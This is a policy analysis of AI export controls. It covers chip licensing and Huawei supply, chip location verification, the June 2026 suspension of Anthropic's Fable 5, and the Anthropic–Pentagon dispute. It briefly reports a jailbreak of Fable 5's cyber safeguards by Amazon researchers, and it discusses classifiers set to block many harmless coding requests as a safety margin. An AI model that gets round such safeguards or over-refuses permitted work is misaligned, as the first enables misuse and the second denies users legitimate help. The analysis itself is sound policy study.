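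The burden will fall unevenly. A local data centre with no Chinese tenants has to apply for a licence but loses no business. An American cloud company in the same country doesn't need the licence, which gives it an advantage over local rivals. Malaysia has the most to lose. Early in 2025, CSIS reported projections that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, would lease 628 megawatts of data centre capacity there by 2027, about 18 per cent of the country's expected total. The rule's exemption for recommender systems may spare some of that capacity, since recommending videos is much of what ByteDance does.

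A Malaysian landlord that cannot get a licence could also offer its Chinese tenants Huawei chips. It might do this even if it has no objection to the American terms, because its customers cannot meet them.

### Can Huawei supply them?

There seems to be no public figure for how many AI chips Huawei exports. Estimates of total Chinese production in 2025 range from 200,000 to 805,000 chips, which is wide enough to support several different arguments.

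The chips are also weaker. The Ascend 910C delivers an estimated 60 to 70 per cent of an H100's performance when running language models, and about a seventh of the B300's speed at the low-precision arithmetic that Nvidia's newest chips are built for, according to *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026). These figures are rough, and a buyer who only wants to run a modest chatbot may not care about the difference. Huawei partly makes up for it by linking chips into large clusters, as The Straits Times notes, though this takes more chips and more electricity. It plans to release its next chip in two versions, the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026).

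Software is another obstacle, because most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and have to adapt their work to run it on Huawei's equivalent, CANN. That matters less to customers who buy an all-in-one box, a product Huawei and Alibaba aim at less technically skilled buyers, according to CNAS.

Huawei's financing is harder to assess because the terms of such deals are rarely public. According to Just Security, China is likely to combine the chips it can spare with other technology and a level of state support that American companies struggle to match. Chinese state banks have provided such support for roads and power stations, but it is not clear how much they have lent for AI chips.

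Critics of strict controls say that buyers will put up with all this if Washington makes buying American chips unpleasant enough. CSIS argues more subtly that telling countries they may not try to compete breeds resentment, and that even countries that accepted American controls on China may now see that Washington could use the same controls against them. They might stay with Nvidia for now but spend the next ten years looking for an alternative.

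CNAS replies that China is short of chips and has kept its limited production for its own companies, so American controls on China help protect American conditions elsewhere. Suppose Chinese companies want 100 units of computing power. They get 60 from Chinese chipmakers and rent 30 from foreign data centres that use American chips, which leaves them 10 short. If the November rule cuts the rented computing power to 10 units, the shortfall grows to 30 and Huawei has less to spare for exports. If the United States instead left rentals at 30 and sold China another 30 units directly, Chinese chipmakers would have 20 left over to sell abroad.

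CNAS gave this warning in December 2025 about large-scale sales of Nvidia's H200. The next month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of refusal for H200 sales to China with case-by-case review. It also capped the volume of sales and required checks on who could use the chips remotely. So the United States attached customer checks even to sales to its main rival, but those sales could make it harder to insist on such checks elsewhere.

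The shortage protects American conditions less well when a buyer needs relatively few chips. CSIS's figures imply a price of about $25,000 for an H100. At that price, the whole $494 million budget of Malaysia's AI project would buy about 20,000 chips, or between 2.5 and 10 per cent of China's estimated production in 2025. China could not supply every country that dislikes American terms, but it could supply Malaysia if Beijing thought the deal important enough. Huawei's decision to rent out computing power overseas from 30 November, even though it could not meet demand at home, suggests that it is willing to make Chinese customers wait.

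For now, the evidence favors those who doubt China's capacity. Buyers have complained about American conditions for almost two years, with no sign that many have switched to Huawei. Production figures for 2027 will be a better test than officials' statements about loyalty.

### Checking where chips are

Conditions on chips are of little use if nobody knows where the chips are. The most promising way to check remotely is to time a signal. A server in a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. Because nothing travels faster than light, the delay gives a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

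A server can limit where a chip could be by timing its reply, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, including the trip there and back, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. A slow reply gives inspectors a reason to visit but doesn't prove smuggling, since it may only mean a bad connection. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that satellite positioning would not work as well, because the signals do not reach inside data centres and are easy to fake.

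The location check shows where a chip is but not who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a chip in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks would help against smuggling but do little to enforce the November limit on Chinese tenants. Enforcing that limit depends on the data centre's operator knowing who its customers are and telling the truth about them.

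Cost estimates for location verification vary with what they include. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts a software-only system at less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects a "feasible but non-trivial cost" for a larger system, in which one organisation keeps track of every chip's intended location, a trusted third party runs the servers and inspectors follow up suspicious results. CSET thinks this would produce useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that its shortcomings have received too little attention.

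None of this would burden an honest buyer much. The buyer would have to leave its chips able to answer messages from outside, which would be a problem for a military data centre cut off from the internet but not for most commercial ones. The same condition could ruin a smuggler's business. In the buyer's test, k is therefore small for the customers a supplier wants and large for the ones it doesn't, so a rival that drops the check should mainly attract smugglers.

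The check could deter more buyers than it first appears, because a government may accept that Washington can see where its chips are and still fear that the next software update will let Washington turn them off. Nvidia has campaigned against "kill switches" and backdoors. According to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the main American bill on the subject cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or a device that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. The fund campaigns for the bill, but it is quoting the text. Foreign buyers would still have to trust that a later law would not require either feature.

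On-site audits can reveal facts that a timed signal cannot, such as whose servers are in the building and who has been paying for them. They also burden the buyer more, because staff have to prepare records and let foreign inspectors look around. Their value depends on surprise. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which would give an operator time to move chips before the inspectors arrived.

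An audit also achieves little if officials do not act on it. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed's sites with the Singapore police in June. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, but the department was slow to impose export restrictions. According to ABC News, President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, enforcement was weak because Washington wanted good relations with Beijing rather than because it feared losing a customer to Huawei.

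The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to include a way to detect whether they have been diverted. The Commerce Department could choose among timed signals, inspections and other methods. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, called the requirement "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could meet the requirement, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

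The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the act in March 2026, and by November negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill, which almost always becomes law. A separate bill to extend export controls to remote access has passed the House. Senators have also proposed forcing the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers, which would impose common rules on two suppliers that had not chosen them. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

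None of these bills had become law by 5 December. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, so even if Congress passes it this month, exporters may not have to comply until December 2027. Huawei plans to be selling both versions of its next chip by then.

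## Safeguards on hosted models and the suspension of June 2026

The developer of a hosted model, unlike the seller of a chip, keeps control of the product after the sale. It can look for misuse, change the safeguards for all its customers at once and withdraw the model within hours. Woodward and Rogoyski borrow two terms for these powers from the political scientists Farrell and Newman, who studied financial messaging and the internet. Whoever controls the hub of a network can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect).

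Anthropic's Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, shows both. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which is better than almost any human expert at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work and released Fable 5 for everyone else. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check users' requests and Fable 5's answers, and block anything that looks like help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. Anthropic admits in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this policy has "real costs for us with customers".

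A hosted model's supplier can also change the product without the buyer noticing. At its release, Fable 5 passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user each time, except when it flagged a request as possible distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger one's answers. *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (Stimson Center, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the silent switches, and that on 11 June Anthropic apologised and made them visible too. The change took two days, and it happened only because customers had found out about the switches.

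### Nineteen days without Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its older models stayed available.

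The government acted after researchers at Amazon reported that they had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It later examined the report and found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same results. David Sacks, who had by then left his post as President Trump's AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused, Asianet Newsable reported.

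Outsiders cannot settle this because the letter is not public. Tech Policy Press, citing a single source, mentions another possible motive, that officials feared a Chinese-linked group had obtained Mythos and might copy its abilities. If that was their motive, it hardly matters that weaker models could match what Fable 5 did in Amazon's tests. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, lists further theories in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, including a quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

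On 26 June the department sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5 only. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. Foreign partners were still waiting for access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic was discussing their access with the government.

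The order also surprised lawyers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software over a network is not an export if no code or technology changes hands. Those opinions were still on its website, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order rested partly on a rule meant to keep goods from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown saw some factual basis for that worry but called it unprecedented to apply the rule to every foreigner in every country. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

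### Stricter safeguards and what they cost

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that Anthropic trained to stop the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives 99.9 per cent, which would mean a tenth as many failures. Neither figure shows much about how well it blocks other techniques. Government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

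The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Because dangerous requests are rare, even a small error rate can flag many more harmless requests than dangerous ones. If 100 requests in a million are dangerous, a classifier that stops 99 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will flag about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly a hundred for each dangerous one it stops.

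For most customers this is a tolerable nuisance. When Fable 5 blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the customer loses only the difference between the two models. That keeps k small in the buyer's test. For professional defenders of computer systems, k is much larger because their work looks most like an attack. Some of them had complained about the original safeguards, and CyberScoop expected the new ones to make the model even harder to use for defence.

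Anthropic tightened the safeguards on Fable 5 and foreign customers could still buy it, although the erosion argument implies looser safeguards on a product with so many competitors. A large part of the explanation must be that the government could keep the whole product off the market. Anthropic could either sell Fable 5 with stricter safeguards or not sell it to foreigners at all, so it could not win customers by waiving the condition. The government did not itself lose the revenue from foreign sales. American and foreign users also got the same classifier, which gave foreign buyers less reason to see it as a condition aimed at them.

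However, this was a fairly easy test. The tightening was narrow, and it came when Fable 5 was new and among the best models available. The episode shows that a government can make a developer strengthen a safeguard and still let it sell abroad, but not whether customers will put up with the extra refusals once a rival's model is as good.

### Politicians react

The withdrawal alarmed foreign governments far more than the classifier did. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke of the risk of depending on a handful of powerful AI tools. *What Export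 Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports calls for AI sovereignty, meaning national control over AI, from both centrists such as France's Gabriel Attal and the Dutch far-right politician Geert Wilders.

Some critics accepted the American security concern. According to Techstrong IT, Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, wrote that the United States was right to take national security seriously. She objected to relying on access that a foreign government could switch off overnight. Her objection was to how the United States used its power, and a different procedure might have met it.

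President Macron of France is one of the loudest advocates of European independence, but within a week of the cut-off he was trying to get the access back. On 17 June he led talks with other G7 leaders and the heads of AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, about supplying the most advanced models through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

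Some businesses had more immediate problems, because they had built Fable 5 into their daily work and it stopped in the middle of tasks. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies not to move straight to another model, because their promises to customers, rules on handling data or industry regulations might require a review first. This is a switching cost like the one that ties an air force to its supplier of spare parts, though much smaller. The firm also told companies to prepare for export controls on other developers' models. A customer who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI would still depend on the same government. OpenAI soon limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

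### Did customers switch?

Rival suppliers tried to profit from the suspension. On 13 June the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised access without borders. The next day Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese developer, promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that none of this was coincidence. That is plausible for the advertising, but nobody can train a large model in a day or two, so neither GLM-5.2 nor Rio's model can have been built in response to the suspension.

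Their best figure on usage comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of traffic among the top models in 2026. This suggests that many developers already had a substitute they were happy to use, at least for some of their work. The rise began long before June, so it is not evidence that the suspension drove customers away. Big companies that buy directly from Anthropic or through a cloud provider may behave differently.

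European spending plans have the same timing problem. The European Commission published its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the suspension. The package aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software, but the Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from. According to Nolan, only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard, and the rest would stay open to all suppliers. The economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble". The French developer Mistral was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion, but talks of that size probably did not start in the four days after the cut-off.

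Anthropic's accounts suggest that customers did not leave in large numbers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the document the company filed before selling shares to the public, puts revenue for July to September at $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent in three months. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this growth was slow by Anthropic's standards and that the company made an operating loss. But the revenue total does not separate foreign customers from American ones, and Fable 5 was on sale for the whole quarter. Foreign customers could also have started looking for a replacement without cancelling yet.

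Mowshowitz blames the slowdown on disappointing models, a strong new model from OpenAI and the data retention that comes with Fable 5. The data retention matters more to the erosion argument than the suspension does, because keeping customers' data for 30 days is a safety condition, and a law firm or hospital with secrets to protect might well choose a supplier that doesn't insist on it. Nobody has separated its effect from that of the other causes. If Anthropic did lose business because of it, some of that business probably went to American competitors, since Mowshowitz says the company struggled relative to OpenAI as well as others.

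There is even a little evidence that buyers signed up during the suspension. On 18 June Anthropic opened an office in Seoul, signed a memorandum on AI safety and cybersecurity with South Korea's science ministry and announced deals with companies including Naver and Samsung SDS, according to Pokee AI's *America's First AI Software Export Ban Leaves Anthropic's Flagship Models Dark*. The parties had presumably negotiated these agreements earlier, and a memorandum commits a government to very little, but they went ahead with the announcement when they could have postponed it.

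### A gift to Chinese suppliers?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the suspension showed every foreign government and business that depending on American AI is risky, and that the easiest alternatives to find are open Chinese models. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, agrees. He writes that customers in Europe and Asia now look to "less erratic sources" and that China is the only real alternative. Neither article gives figures for customers who left after 12 June. Lewis's claim is a reasonable forecast, but he states it as something that has already happened.

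Froman, more cautiously, thinks foreign buyers face a choice between models they could lose at any time and domestic or open ones, mostly Chinese, which are somewhat less capable and carry their own risks. Some may choose the weaker model to stay independent. Under the buyer's test, the suspension reduced the value of the American offer without improving the Chinese one.

The case for the suspension starts with Mythos 5's abilities. If a bypass had given the public full access to them, banks, hospitals and power grids would have been at risk, and waiting for a proper procedure could have been reckless. Sacks stressed that the warning came from a credible partner whom both the company and the government trusted. He was bewildered that Anthropic would not comply with the kind of safety request it had always called its highest priority.

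Anthropic's statement on the night of the order said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". But it objected that the order met none of these standards, and that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases if applied to everyone. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government gave the objection some support by letting Fable 5 back on sale after less than three weeks with one added classifier.

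Lewis goes further, and thinks the danger itself was exaggerated. He points out that several other countries have hacking abilities close to America's, and that the real problem is badly written software. The Stimson Center also wants more effort put into fixing software, partly because it expects an open model with similar abilities within a year. Blocking a dangerous release can still be useful, because a delay of some months gives defenders time to repair their systems. Anthropic gave Mythos to the operators of critical infrastructure first for this reason.

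### GPS and Galileo

Allies have built a substitute for an American technology before. The United States developed GPS for its armed forces and let civilians use it for free, but for years it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the mere possibility of denial led Europe to fund its own system, Galileo, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Together the three systems cost tens of billions of dollars. Europe went ahead despite decades of alliance with Washington because no promise of continued access could be entirely credible.

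That probably gives too much credit to the fear of being denied GPS, since Europe also wanted work for its space industry. Galileo began offering services only in December 2016, and most new phones use it together with GPS. Europeans kept using the American system, but Galileo meant that losing it would hurt them less, and that was enough to reduce American leverage.

If AI follows the same pattern, revenue and usage figures could look healthy for years while conditions became harder to impose. A European ministry might keep paying for Fable 5 and also fund a weaker model as a fallback. It would then be freer to refuse an audit or a use restriction.

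However, a substitute for a frontier model is harder to maintain than a substitute for GPS, because a navigation satellite works for many years while a leading AI model is out of date within months. By Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate, keeping up with the best models costs between 2 and 3.5 times as much each year as it did the year before, so after three years the bill would be 8 to 43 times as large. They conclude that most countries cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace, but could run other people's models on their own machines and share computing power with their neighbours. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should concentrate on smaller and more efficient models, and doubted that closing a gap of a few percentage points was worth a race.

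### Predictable conditions and sudden withdrawal

A threat to cut off access works as a condition only if the buyer can keep access by obeying the rules. Suppose a buyer values access at 50 and has a 40 per cent chance of losing it if it breaks the rules. Its expected loss is 20 if it breaks them and zero if it obeys.

If there is also a 20 per cent chance that the supplier's government will cut the buyer off for reasons unrelated to the buyer's behaviour, even an obedient buyer has an expected loss of 10. A buyer that would previously have accepted losing up to 15 to meet the conditions will now accept losing only 5. The threat also deters less, because breaking the rules adds 16 to the expected loss instead of 20, since one time in five the buyer would have lost access anyway. Arbitrary withdrawal therefore makes buyers less willing to accept conditions and less willing to obey those they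 have accepted.

The suspension of June 2026 was arbitrary from a foreign customer's point of view. A hospital in Manchester that had followed every rule in its contract would still have lost Fable 5 at the same moment as everyone else. The new classifier is much more predictable, because customers know that the model refuses certain requests, receive a notice when it does, and can plan around it.

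Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, drew a similar distinction in comments reported by CyberScoop. He called the Biden administration's proposed AI rules flawed and overly complex but predictable, and accused its successor of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He also found it odd that the same bureau had stopped Fable 5 but was allowing sales of advanced chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds.

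Several proposals would make withdrawal more predictable. Mayer Brown suggests the department could publish the technical thresholds at which a model becomes a concern. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would be used to score each bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the bypass Amazon reported would score very low on the first measure. An agreed scale could also help suppliers hold one another to the same standard, though the partners Anthropic names are American and Anthropic wrote the first draft.

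A government cannot be fully predictable in an emergency. The November chip rule gave data centres 90 days to get a licence, but a government that finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted model cannot leave it open to attackers for that long. It could still say in advance what kinds of flaw would lead to withdrawal, and exempt customers it has good reason to trust. The exemptions of 26 June covered some American organisations, but they came two weeks late.

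A supplier can spare trusted customers from a suspension only if it knows who they are. Anthropic cut off everyone partly because it could not tell its foreign users from its American ones. Buyers usually regard identity checks as a burden, but such checks might have let Anthropic keep serving an allied hospital while officials examined the bypass, if the government had allowed an exception. Nearly all the commitments Anthropic made when Fable 5 returned, such as early access to new models and faster warnings about bypasses, were to the US government, and none promised foreign customers any notice.

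## Use restrictions set by AI companies

An AI company can forbid particular uses of its model even if no government asks it to. It usually does so in a usage policy, a list of prohibited uses that customers accept as part of their contract. It also needs a way to catch customers who break the policy. Anthropic runs classifiers, trains the public versions of its model Claude to decline dangerous requests, and reviews past use for patterns of misuse.

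These methods work best when a forbidden request looks different from a permitted one. A request to write malicious software is fairly easy to recognise, but a request to match names against phone locations might be worded identically whether an officer is looking for a kidnapper or for protesters. To prevent surveillance, a company therefore has to rely heavily on its contract and on the customer's wish to keep it.

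Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the closest test of whether a company can keep such a limit in place. The case did not involve exports, but the Pentagon was a powerful government customer with several other suppliers to choose from.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, most of them through contractors' systems. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human intervention.

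Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It could not read the military's prompts or shut down a model it had delivered. The military version scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores. Anthropic's control over the delivered models was much closer to a chip seller's control over the chips it has sold than to Anthropic's control over Fable 5.

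In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for weapons uses where a mistake could be so grave.

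Pentagon officials said they did not want to do either of these things but would not give a private company the final say, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. If they meant it, the restrictions ruled out almost nothing the department wanted to do, and officials objected only to the loss of control. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

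Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a reasonable worry for an army, even about a restriction it never expected to break.

The Pentagon also had an alternative by then. Claude had been the only model on the military's most sensitive systems, but Elon Musk's company xAI had just agreed to supply its model Grok for all lawful uses, as Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported on 23 February. The next day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the department had "many other vendors to choose from" and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to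 stop using its products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for foreign adversaries. He also said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

### A buyer that can punish

Losing the contract would not have hurt Anthropic much, because it was worth at most $25 million a quarter on average and the company's quarterly revenue runs to billions. The designation was a bigger threat. Anthropic told the court it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

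The earlier inequality needs another term to cover this. If the buyer can impose a penalty f on a supplier that refuses, the supplier waives the condition when

m + f > h − r

With a margin of 10, a harm of 30 and no rival, the supplier refuses as long as the penalty, f, is below 20. Above 20, it agrees even though the buyer has no other supplier. A government can make the penalty very large for a company based in its own country. A foreign ministry can usually do little more than buy elsewhere or shut the company out of its market, so exporters probably face less pressure than the company in the Pentagon dispute did.

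### What the other suppliers signed

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February and published some of the wording the next day. The Information, a technology news site, reported the wording of Google's agreement. xAI's terms are known only from officials' accounts.

| Supplier | Permitted use | Surveillance and autonomous weapons | Who controls the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
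| Anthropic, until 2026 | Many military uses | Both banned | Anthropic trained the model but could not change it after delivery |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No deliberate surveillance of Americans; no autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not be used" for either without appropriate human oversight | Google, but it must help adjust them on request |
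| xAI | All lawful uses | No published limit | Not published |

OpenAI claims in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its contract has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. The claim is plausible as far as enforcement goes, because OpenAI's model runs only in the cloud, where the company operates and updates its own classifiers, and its security-cleared staff work with the military. OpenAI has not agreed to put the model on devices such as drones.

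The wording is weaker, though, because it rules out directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the Pentagon writes department policy. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. But in the published extract, only the directive on testing autonomous weapons has a date that would fix which version applies.

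On 2 March OpenAI added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. It also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The ban covers a real gap, but it does not prevent collection that the user did not intend, which Amodei had worried about. The Intercept (2026) also pointed out that outsiders have no way to check that the limits hold.

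Google signed an AI deal with the Pentagon in April. The contract gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google says it remains committed to keeping AI out of domestic mass surveillance and out of autonomous weapons that lack human oversight.

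OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms as OpenAI. Those terms could have become a common minimum if the other companies had insisted on them, but Google accepted looser ones two months later.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. The law at issue in the California court concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a military system. In August the judge ruled that Anthropic did not fit that description and that the government had illegally punished it for criticising official policy. She noted that the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had written to Amodei, "we are very close here". Her ruling protects a company from punishment for its restrictions, but she also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose any AI supplier it liked, so the company can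 still lose the customer.

In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The law covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that good intentions make no difference. Anthropic said it had no back door or kill switch, but the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever.

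Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had only deceptive acts in mind, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the label. The majority's reasoning might apply even more strongly to OpenAI, which can change its safeguards while the military is using the model. The Pentagon accepted that arrangement, but the ruling could help it demand looser safeguards later.

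On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former officials, including two former national security advisers, filed a brief in support, arguing that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The court had not decided by 20 November, and the designation stands until it agrees to a rehearing. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that day that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings before.

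### Did the refusal achieve anything?

The Pentagon replaced Claude over several months, after officials admitted in February that doing so would be very difficult. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by 10 September they had moved about 90 per cent of classified work to other models and expected to finish that month. Michael said that military users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. He had a strong incentive to say this, but if he is right, Claude had close substitutes.

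The government was less willing to do without Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model. In April, weeks after the ban, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on it. The California judge cited news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun using it. A supplier in a dispute with a buyer over one product can evidently still sell that buyer another that is harder to replace.

Anthropic kept its last two limits but lost the Pentagon as a customer, so those limits no longer cover the work that moved to other models. A comparison of Anthropic's contracts would miss this change because it would show no erosion after the ultimatum. Anthropic had also given up most of its other restrictions during the negotiations, and the rivals that took over the work accepted weaker terms. Google must adjust its safety settings on request, which makes lax enforcement likely too. Outsiders cannot tell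 whether the Pentagon has broken any of these limits, because the work is classified.

If the Pentagon never wanted to use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, Anthropic's refusal prevented nothing in the short term. If it did, it now has other models to use, so h − r is small. For weapons, the refusal could even do harm. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough, and a replacement might be less reliable.

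The best case for Anthropic's refusal is that it changed what other companies thought they could sign. OpenAI added its surveillance wording four days later. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and more than 580 Google employees signed a letter against their company's deal, according to The Next Web. Google signed anyway, but it dropped out of a Pentagon drone-swarm contest. These effects are modest, and OpenAI might have clarified its contract without Anthropic's example. But a company that depends on scarce researchers has to consider what those researchers will tolerate as well as what its customers want.

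### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Competition can also weaken promises that companies make about their own conduct without customers asking for them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes the safeguards the company requires before releasing a model with dangerous abilities. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

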